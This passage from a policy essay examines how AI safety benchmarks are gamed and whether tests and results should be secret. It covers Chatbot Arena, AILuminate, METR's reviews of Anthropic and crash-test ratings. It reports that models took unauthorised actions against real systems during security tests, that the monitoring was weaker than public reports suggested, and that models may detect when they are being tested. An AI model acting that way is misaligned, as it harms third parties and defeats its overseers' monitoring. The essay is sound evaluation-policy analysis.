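or 0.95 percentage points. On average, the highest of 27 independent scores will be about two standard deviations above the true rate, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 91.9%. The reported rate of unsafe answers falls from 10% to 8.1%, although none of the versions is any safer than the others.

That calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the gain. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would cut it to about one point. A longer test would also reduce the gain, to only 0.6 points with 10,000 items and independent errors.

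In practice the versions also differ in quality, and it is fine to test several and release the best. It is a problem if customers get a different version from the one that earned the high score. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena did not guarantee that the two were the same. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as admitting that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

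Private testing also gave companies more of the public's questions to train on. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's extra training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which matches the result of the near-duplicates study.

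Hiding the test questions cannot stop a developer from publishing only its best result, because the developer needs to see only the scores to choose one. Developers can do this because their other scores stay secret, so Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

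### When a secret test gets more faults repaired

Ratings should be accurate, but they should also lead developers to make their models safer, and a secret test is sometimes worse for that second purpose than an announced one. The economist Edward Lazear showed why by comparing school exams with speeding. Police can tell drivers which stretches of road they will watch or keep the locations secret.

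The same logic applies to a developer whose model has 100 possible faults. The tester will check for 10 of them, and each fault it finds costs the developer 100 in lost business. If the test is secret, each fault has a one in ten chance of being on it, so leaving a fault alone costs the developer 10 on average. If the tester announces the list, leaving a listed fault alone costs 100 and leaving any other fault alone costs nothing. The developer repairs a fault whenever the repair costs less than leaving it alone.

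| Cost of one repair | Faults repaired before a secret test | Faults repaired before an announced test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a repair costs c, the test has a chance p of covering any given fault, and each fault found carries a penalty F. A secret test gets every fault repaired if c < pF and none otherwise, while an announced test gets the listed faults repaired if c < F. Secrecy spreads the incentive over all the faults, so it works only if the incentive to repair each one remains strong enough. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements of an exam to students who find learning difficult.

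High stakes therefore favour secrecy. If a repair costs 20 and the penalty rises from 100 to 300, each unrepaired fault costs the developer 30 on average under a secret test, so the developer repairs all 100 faults. A tester can get a similar result by checking more faults, which is easier with software than with speeding drivers. If little depends on the score, as with a voluntary rating that few buyers have heard of, announcing the test at least gets some faults repaired. Neither kind of test achieves anything if nobody outside the company acts on the score, because the penalty F is then zero.

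The example assumes that the developer knows the odds and the penalty, that all faults are equally harmful, and that each needs a separate repair. The last assumption is probably the least realistic for AI. Suppose the developer could also buy one general improvement that removes all 100 faults for 300. Before an announced test, it would still patch just the 10 listed faults, for 50 if each repair costs 5 or 200 if each costs 20. Before a secret test, it would buy the general improvement, because patching every fault would cost 500 or 2,000 and doing nothing would cost 1,000 in penalties. If such improvements exist, secrecy can be better even where individual repairs are expensive.

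Testers can combine openness with secrecy by announcing the kinds of fault they will look for and hiding the particular test items, much as a crash-test programme can announce the type of collision but pick some impact points at random. Developers then know where to direct their effort but can't rely on fixing a short list of known items.

### How testers hide items and publish scores

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts designed to get a harmful answer, spread evenly over 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and chemical or biological weapons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). MLCommons randomly divides them into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set and developers can request the rest, but the official set is confidential. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official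 set to check whether models have become too well adapted to the old ones.

The grades are public and run from Poor to Excellent. Most depend on how a model compares with a reference system, which is based on the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A model gets Very Good if its rate of unsafe answers is at most half the reference rate, and Poor if its rate is at least three times the reference rate. For example, if the reference system gave unsafe answers to 4% of prompts, the limits would be 2% and 12%. Excellent requires a rate of no more than 0.1%, regardless of the reference rate.

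MLCommons also keeps secret which AI models mark the answers and how it combines their verdicts. A developer that had the markers could use them as a filter and block every answer they would mark as a fail. Its product would then get a perfect score even though the markers make mistakes. Hiding the questions is therefore not enough for an automatically marked test if developers can get the marker.

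AILuminate's weak point is the similarity between its practice and official prompts. The same suppliers wrote both sets and were allowed to produce several prompts from one original idea. Given the findings on near-duplicates, a developer that trained on the practice set might improve its official grade without making its model much safer against other requests. The reserve prompts might not reveal this if they have the same style. New prompts from a supplier that had never seen the existing ones could provide a better check.

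Cruz and Aji would go further and hide the type of task. They propose an occasional event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which developers know the rules in advance but not whether their models will face reasoning problems, information extraction or something else. Each developer commits to one version of its model before the organisers reveal the tasks, which also removes the advantage of entering 27 versions. The organisers run every model under the same conditions, then publish the tasks and the scoring code.

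The organisers would first publish a hash of the file containing the tasks, a short code calculated from the file that would change if the file did. Once the tasks are public, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the organisers didn't change the tasks after seeing the entries.

An annual exam would be too slow for models that change every few weeks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a continuous version, in which testers replace a fixed share of the questions each round. They can release the retired questions to researchers, but they never use them for scoring again.

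Liang and colleagues have built a test that they use only once. Every six months, their software generates new questions from recently posted research papers. A model might have to put shuffled sentences back in order, fill a gap, or choose the passage that comes next. After the evaluation, the researchers publish the questions and mark them as expired. They also compare each model's score on the hidden test with its score on a public test in the same field. For a single pair of tests, their measure is

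2(P − H) / (P + H),

where P is the public score and H is the hidden one. A model that scores 80 on the public test and 60 on the hidden one gets 0.29, while equal scores give zero. A high number doesn't prove that a model has seen the public test, since the hidden test may simply be harder. But if one model gets 0.29 and its competitors get 0.05 on the same pair of tests, its public score deserves some suspicion.

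Safety testers will find it harder to produce new test items, because new research papers don't provide a steady supply of harmful requests with agreed right answers. Some retired items would also be too useful to attackers to publish.

### Whether hidden tests bring scores closer to users' experience

No real experiment has compared an AI market with public tests to the same market with hidden ones. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated such an experiment in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Their simulation, built mostly at Stanford, has six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, investors and the press. Over 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, while up to 13 benchmarks score them on a mixture of six abilities. In the main runs, language models made decisions for the developers, the regulator and the investors.

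The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it best matched. When all 13 benchmarks switched from public to private tests, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on the three that covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. When simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

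The gap could widen because the hidden versions weighted each ability slightly differently. The clinical reasoning test mainly measured knowledge, but its hidden version gave more weight to general reasoning, where developers were stronger. In a simplified version with two abilities, suppose a model scores 60 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. With knowledge weighted at 65% and reasoning at 35%, its overall score is 67. If the hidden test weights the two equally, the score rises to 70, though the model is no more useful to a doctor.

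When the hidden tests had the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the runs with simple rules, over 90% of the change came from the different marking, and the developers built almost the same models as before. So in this simulation, hidden tests mostly changed how well the scores matched users' experience. Lazear's argument implies a larger effect on developers' behaviour, but the simulation tests this only weakly, because the simulated developers were not told to look for ways around a hidden test.

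Dave and colleagues present the results as hypotheses to test, not as forecasts. They chose the weights themselves, and when they counted only the consumers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. A hidden test has to measure the right thing, and that seems likely to be true outside the simulation too. If a tester hides a badly chosen set of questions, the score will be hard to game but still misleading.

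### The objection that nobody can check a hidden test

Bad questions are also harder to find when they are secret. Cruz and Aji describe how Vendrow and colleagues corrected errors in the public test GSM8k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes on the original test, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. Outsiders could not have corrected a hidden test this way, and the two models would still have looked equally good.

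Wohnig and colleagues also worry about the power of whoever runs a private benchmark. The operator decides which questions go in, who may take the test and how to score it, and everyone else has to accept the result. Outsiders may not know who has seen the questions. Branford and Kraft give the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the test, and the two organisations kept this quiet until OpenAI had used it to promote its o3 model in late 2024. Only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems.

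Releasing the questions later answers much of this, because researchers can then look for errors and rerun the test on any model that is still available. Wohnig and colleagues also propose that testers reveal a random sample of questions for other testers to check. Neither remedy is complete. Buyers may have relied on the scores for months before outsiders find the errors. A hash proves that the questions stayed the same, but not that they were good. If questions are too dangerous to release, somebody independent of both the tester and the developer would have to inspect them in private. Withholding the questions also doesn't guarantee a valid result, since a developer may record them when the test runs on its own servers, and a model may detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions.

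### The objection that developers learn less

A developer that hears only that its model scored 88% doesn't know what to repair. This is a drawback because safety tests are partly meant to help developers find dangerous behaviour before the public does. Lazear's argument also favours an announced test in this case, since finding a fault without guidance makes the repair more expensive. Small developers without their own testers would suffer most.

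AILuminate reduces the drawback of hidden questions by giving a separate grade for each hazard along with the practice prompts. A developer graded Poor for self-harm can use the 1,000 practice prompts on that hazard to find out what its model does wrong. This is more useful than an overall score, but every extra detail also makes the test easier to train for. A tester could give the developer some of the questions its model failed and stop using them for scoring. That would give the developer specific cases to study without spoiling the next test.

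Retiring questions makes a hidden test expensive, since somebody has to write the replacements. MLCommons hired three main suppliers for AILuminate's prompts and used volunteers to check samples for realism. New questions also make it harder to follow progress over time. A model that scores 92% this year may be no safer than one that scored 90% last year if the new questions are easier. The tester can check by running last year's model on this year's questions, provided the developer still offers that model.

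## The case for keeping the results confidential

Some developers and officials want to keep an evaluation's results confidential as well as its questions, sharing the findings only among the developer, the evaluator and perhaps a government. They rarely defend complete secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which the company shows confidential evidence to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions about risk.

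Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, when an evaluator publishes a conclusion that depends on facts missing from the report. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement because they cannot examine the evidence themselves.

### Findings that would help an attacker

Publishing a full account of a safety test could help someone plan an attack, because it may include the requests that got past the model's safeguards, the dangerous tasks the model does best, and the behaviour that the company's monitoring missed.

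Software security has long handled this problem by delaying publication. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days. Secrecy protects users while the flaw is unfixed, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to fix it.

Anthropic similarly disclosed a lapse in its own protections after the lapse had ended. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic made this public in August 2026, about four months after the lapse ended. Announcing the lapse while the filters were still off would have alerted any ill-intentioned contractor to it.

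Delaying publication works less well when nobody can fix the weakness. A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Details of how to misuse such a model may have to stay secret for as long as people use it.

The security argument for confidentiality is much stronger for the details of attacks than for grades. FAR.AI's estimate that a working attack on Grok 4.5 would cost $58 may help an attacker choose which model to try first, but it doesn't show them what to type. They could learn nearly as much by trying a few models.

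### What developers show in private

A better argument for confidentiality is that it lets evaluators see more. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and an internal review, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

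The access grew during 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with the researchers who could explain them. No outsider could have produced those measurements by prompting a public model. In a June progress report, METR (2026) had already said that deeper access let it state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

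Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal problems that the company has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in another set of transcripts, which they came across while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

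Evaluators who publicly compare companies may find it hard to get confidential access to them. Shlegeris argues that if an assessment makes companies easy to compare, each has more to lose by sharing private information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which Shlegeris describes as deliberately very hard to use for comparing them. If the report had ranked the companies, one that expected to come last might have declined to take part.

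In these cases, developers gave evaluators a lot of access under confidential terms, but confidentiality may not have been the reason. Anthropic, for example, was also under pressure from a run of incidents and had pledged to accept more outside scrutiny. Nobody has compared what the same developer reveals under open and confidential terms. A law could also compel access, as it does for bank supervisors, although they still keep their ratings confidential.

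### Trade secrets

Evaluators with deep access may learn how a company trains its models or how much computing power it uses. A developer could lose an expensive advantage if a competitor read about it in a safety report. Developers say the loss would also be bad for safety. Anthropic told METR that it redacted a November 2026 assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could show other companies how to go faster.

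This is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given cut protects safety or profits. Secrecy also has a downside for safety. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, says companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make private sharing difficult. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that these documents seldom contain enough detail for a competitor to copy what works.

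It would make sense to treat secrets about training more capable models, which would help competitors go faster, differently from secrets about catching misbehaving models, which would help them make their products safer. Some evidence concerns both capability and safety. For example, finding out whether AI is speeding up a company's research requires looking at how fast its models are improving, which the company has good commercial reasons to hide.

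### Findings that people would misread

Raw results can mislead people who do not know how a test worked. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A newspaper could easily have reported the first figure as the speed of AI progress. Brinsa explains that the figures differ because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may produce nothing useful.

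Test results can also mislead readers who don't know the test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Under those conditions, "Claude misbehaves a fifth of the time" would be a poor summary for somebody choosing a chatbot.

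But the institute published that finding, named the model and described the conditions, so readers could judge for themselves. The risk of misreading is a better reason to explain results than to hide them. Insiders also make mistakes that outsiders catch. METR (2026), which had access to the responses from an Anthropic staff survey, found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the survey for its February risk report. METR also thought the survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions.

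### What the law makes public

European and American rules already separate the evidence officials see from what the public sees. A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends the European Commission's AI Office a full report on any model in the highest-risk class by the time it releases the model. The report explains how the company assessed the risks, what its evaluations found and how it justified the release, and includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

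The public gets less, because signatories promise to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce the largest risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code does not commit the AI Office to publishing the full reports, and the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptional amount of computing power. The summary must include the results and the role of third-party evaluators. Developers may redact the document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those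 concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

In California, some information goes only to officials. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers also report serious safety incidents to the office, which will publish an anonymized annual summary from 2027.

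New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its rules on publication and redaction closely follow California's. Developers will report serious incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. Neither state requires a public grade or makes developers run the same tests, so the published results may still be impossible to compare.

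### The secret American framework

The federal government has gone much further towards secrecy. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for developers to submit models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials showed a draft of the framework to selected companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

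Reporters have learned some of the framework's contents. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes reporting that officials will test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks and share the models with federal agencies and trusted companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding the framework.

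The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, used to publish some of its evaluations. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised.

Most of the arguments for confidential results do not justify keeping the testing rules secret. A classified test of hacking skill may need to stay secret, but publishing which companies qualify, who sees the results and what follows from a bad one would give an attacker little help. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that an unpublished testing regime conflicts with the rule of law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more regulation than Cato does, makes a similar complaint, comparing AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know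 how regulators define a violation. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued four federal agencies for details.

Britain has become somewhat more open. The AI Security Institute still withholds its test items and many results, but it named the model in its August 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, which it had not done in some earlier reports. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident alongside further work by the institute. A government tester can therefore publish a damaging finding about a named product and continue to work with its developer.

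### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the clearest example of what confidential evidence can change. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" in February to low as of mid-July.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

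Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Private access therefore made their review more accurate. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving the examples out, since describing what monitors miss could help somebody get past them.

The same fact counts against relying on the public version. A careful reader in August would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way of knowing it. Even after October, readers knew the monitoring was weaker than it had looked, but not by how much. The reviewers were also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could assess the examples Anthropic chose to include, but not look for others.

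Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions during publication. Even an unused veto matters, because the public cannot tell how many reviews a developer has blocked. Favourable reviews are therefore weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked unfavourable ones.

Redaction can change the meaning of a claim, as it did in a disagreement about the pace of research. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

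The public wording was literally true of the central estimate, but the estimate was too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and two to mean anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reader of the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect this.

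METR did its own study, with much more access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. In the main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

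Because the range is so wide, the other evidence matters a great deal, and Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion but cannot work out whether they would have settled on two themselves. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Whether the evaluator stays independent

If the public has to trust the evaluator, the evaluator's independence matters a great deal. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small for the job and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside.

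METR can answer part of this criticism. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and credits for using them. Its terms have also improved since Gyges wrote in September. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk team and gave up any veto over their published analysis. The company kept the right to redact confidential information.

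METR's conduct is also some evidence of independence. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate", which an evaluator reluctant to criticize its host would be unlikely to do. But METR reached broadly the same overall verdict as Anthropic each time, so nobody knows what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. METR would have the strongest incentive to stay quiet then, because Anthropic could respond by ending its access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

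A simple calculation shows how much independence the public needs. Suppose an evaluator with private access would find a serious problem, if there is one, with probability a. An evaluator who works in the open sees less and would find it with probability b. The private evaluator stays silent about a fraction q of the problems it finds, and neither evaluator raises false alarms. The public is more likely to hear about a problem from the private evaluator if

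a(1 − q) > b.

If private access raises the chance of finding a problem from 50% to 90%, a private evaluator could suppress up to 44% of its bad findings and the public would still hear about at least as many problems as it would from an open evaluator. Deep access can therefore make up for a good deal of suppression. If it raises the chance only to 60%, the limit falls to 17%. The calculation leaves out the problems that other people can find in open evidence after the evaluator has missed them. It also assumes that the evaluator suppresses findings at random, whereas it would probably be most tempted to suppress the worst ones.

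A company would find it harder to influence several evaluators with the same access than to influence one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. Having several evaluators protects the public only if they examine the same questions and publish their disagreements. Otherwise a developer could give its hardest questions to its friendliest evaluator.

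### Unequal treatment

Confidential arrangements can favour the companies that are already part of them. Semafor reported that companies that were not briefed on the American framework may know too little about it to volunteer for a review. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to new models. A security company among them could prepare for a model's hacking abilities weeks before its competitors.

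Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If officials ask one developer to delay a model and let a similar one through, neither the first developer nor a court or journalist can compare the two results. The obvious answer is to publish the rules and apply them to everyone, while keeping sensitive results private. California does something close to this. A competitor there may not know what a developer redacted, but it knows both companies had to justify their redactions on the same grounds.

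Customers and the wider public are at a disadvantage even when officials treat all developers alike, because they bear much of the risk but are the only group in the arrangement with no access to the findings. Telling a government is a partial substitute for telling the public if the government can act on what it learns, as the AI Office can under the AI Act. It is a poor substitute if the scheme is voluntary and the officials who run it also want the country's AI companies to win.

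### Publishing the verdict without the details

The usual reply to these objections is that evaluators should publish their conclusions and withhold the evidence. Cotra thinks this would disclose too little while the science is immature. An auditor can give a simple opinion on a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to check them, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. If evaluators publish only their opinions, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that favors the developer. Cotra accepts some redactions for trade secrets but wants readers to have enough evidence to reach their own view.

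METR's practice falls between publishing only a verdict and disclosing everything. METR negotiates the right to state whether the developer redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers can treat it as nearly complete. In the November assessment, METR warns that some redacted information was important to its conclusions and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

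The October review also gave the direction of the difference, which was even more useful. Stating that the hidden evidence made the monitoring look weaker reveals nothing about how to evade it, but corrects the impression left by the public report. Evaluators could do this routinely while revealing few trade secrets, though developers might not like it.

Evaluators also have to decide how to judge what a developer refuses to show them, and Shlegeris explains why this is difficult. If they give their best guess, a company with an unusually bad secret gains by keeping it, but if they assume the worst, the company can dismiss the result as uninformed. When AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies' safety practices, marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. An evaluator could keep risk and access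 separate by publishing its best estimate of the risk alongside a mark for how much access the developer gave.

A verdict is also more believable if somebody may check it later. Under California's five-year rule, an investigator could compare a redacted report with the original after an accident, which gives developers a reason to keep their public summaries close to the private versions.

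## What published crash-test ratings did to car design

Several groups that rate AI models hope to repeat what crash tests did for cars. The United States keeps a count of fatal crashes on its public roads, so researchers can check that record unusually well by comparing deaths with test scores. Carmakers redesigned their cars to get better ratings, and some people probably survived crashes as a result. Some carmakers also strengthened only the side of the car they expected testers to hit.

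### Who rates cars and who pays

The US government's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has crash-tested cars for consumers since 1978. It now uses a five-star scale, on which most cars get four or five stars and very few get less than three, according to Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*. Crashing cars is expensive, and NHTSA leaves many models untested, as Duong and Scott (2025) point out in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*

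The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, started its own crash tests in 1995. It rates a car as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test, and gives a Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well enough across the tests. Insurers have contributed about $600 million to the institute and its sister organisation (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*). Insurers pay for many crash injuries, so they have a reason to want ratings that make cars safer.

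Euro NCAP rates cars in Europe on a five-star scale. Its members and European governments fund it, and carmakers do not have to take part (What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*). Even so, about 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating. Whoever nominates a model, sometimes the manufacturer, pays for the tests and for publishing the result.

A carmaker that pays for its own rating might be tempted to submit a specially strengthened car. Euro NCAP makes this difficult by choosing the individual cars itself, sometimes at random in the factory, as *The Car Selection Explained* describes. IIHS buys its cars from dealers like any other customer. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, did not guarantee that the AI model it scored was the one later released to the public.

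Some published ratings are based on crash tests run by the carmaker rather than the rating organisation. IIHS based its good ratings of the 2026 Tesla Model Y for small overlap and side crashes on tests that Tesla had run (IIHS's *2026 Tesla Model Y*). Carmakers must send IIHS video, photographs, measurements of the damage to the cabin and readings from the dummies' sensors. IIHS's policy is to publish summary measurements and destroy the rest (IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests*, 2024).

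How many of a manufacturer's own test results IIHS accepts depends on the company's history with the institute. A new company with no record can submit only the passenger-side small overlap test, and only if the car has already earned a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side test. IIHS accepts no manufacturer's results for headlights or for its updated moderate overlap test. Part of the evidence behind car ratings is therefore as confidential as what METR sees at Anthropic, but anyone with enough money can buy a Model Y and crash-test it.

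### How one test changed 97 vehicles

By 2012 nearly every new car was getting a good rating in the main IIHS frontal test, the moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. When IIHS looked at frontal crashes that had killed or seriously injured drivers of these good-rated cars, it found that about a quarter were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner hits something, such as a tree or another car.

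The institute then added a small overlap test, in which a car travels at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that covers a quarter of its width on the driver's side. The barrier usually misses the main front structure, which would otherwise absorb much of the energy, so the cabin and other parts take most of it. About 10% of the first cars tested got a good rating and 40% got a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

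Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then got a good rating (IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016)). The most common change was a stronger cabin. This sometimes took only a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, which nobody could see from the outside. By 2023 almost every car IIHS tested got a good rating.

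The side-impact test has a similar history. About a third of cars got a good rating in its first two years, from 2003, but by January 2011, 78% of current designs had one (IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011)). A test that every car passes doesn't help buyers choose, so IIHS eventually replaced the side-impact test with one that has 82% more crash energy. AI testers have to replace their benchmarks for the same reason, though usually much sooner.

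Carmakers cannot respond instantly to crash-test ratings. Liu and colleagues found that a model newly won an IIHS award in about 14% of the years when it had a major redesign, and in only 3% of other years. Major redesigns happen roughly every five years.

### Whether drivers of better-rated cars die less often

A high score matters only if it corresponds to safety on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The researchers divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes. They controlled for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

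The benefit was 11% for an acceptable rating and 5% for a marginal one, though the 5% figure was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from getting out of the bottom grades, and moving from acceptable to good made almost no measurable difference.

The 12% reduction covers all frontal crashes, because the federal records don't identify small overlap crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths, and the better designs helped only in those crashes, the reduction in them would be about 48%. This rough calculation shows how a modest average could hide a large benefit in the crashes that the test imitates.

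The side-impact ratings predicted deaths much more strongly. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, found that drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in driver's-side crashes than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 64% for acceptable-rated cars and 49% for marginal-rated cars. They used a similar calculation, again controlling for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. They also excluded cars without side airbags, so airbags alone don't explain the result.

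The earlier *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) compared deaths per registered vehicle and found a less consistent pattern. Cars rated good generally did better than cars rated poor, but the middle grades did not always fall in between. Farmer then looked at crashes between two cars, a fairer comparison because both drivers are in the same collision. When a good-rated car and a similar poor-rated one collided, the odds of death were 34% lower in the good-rated car, but this difference could have been due to chance. In head-on crashes the odds were 74% lower, with a margin of error from 28% to 91%.

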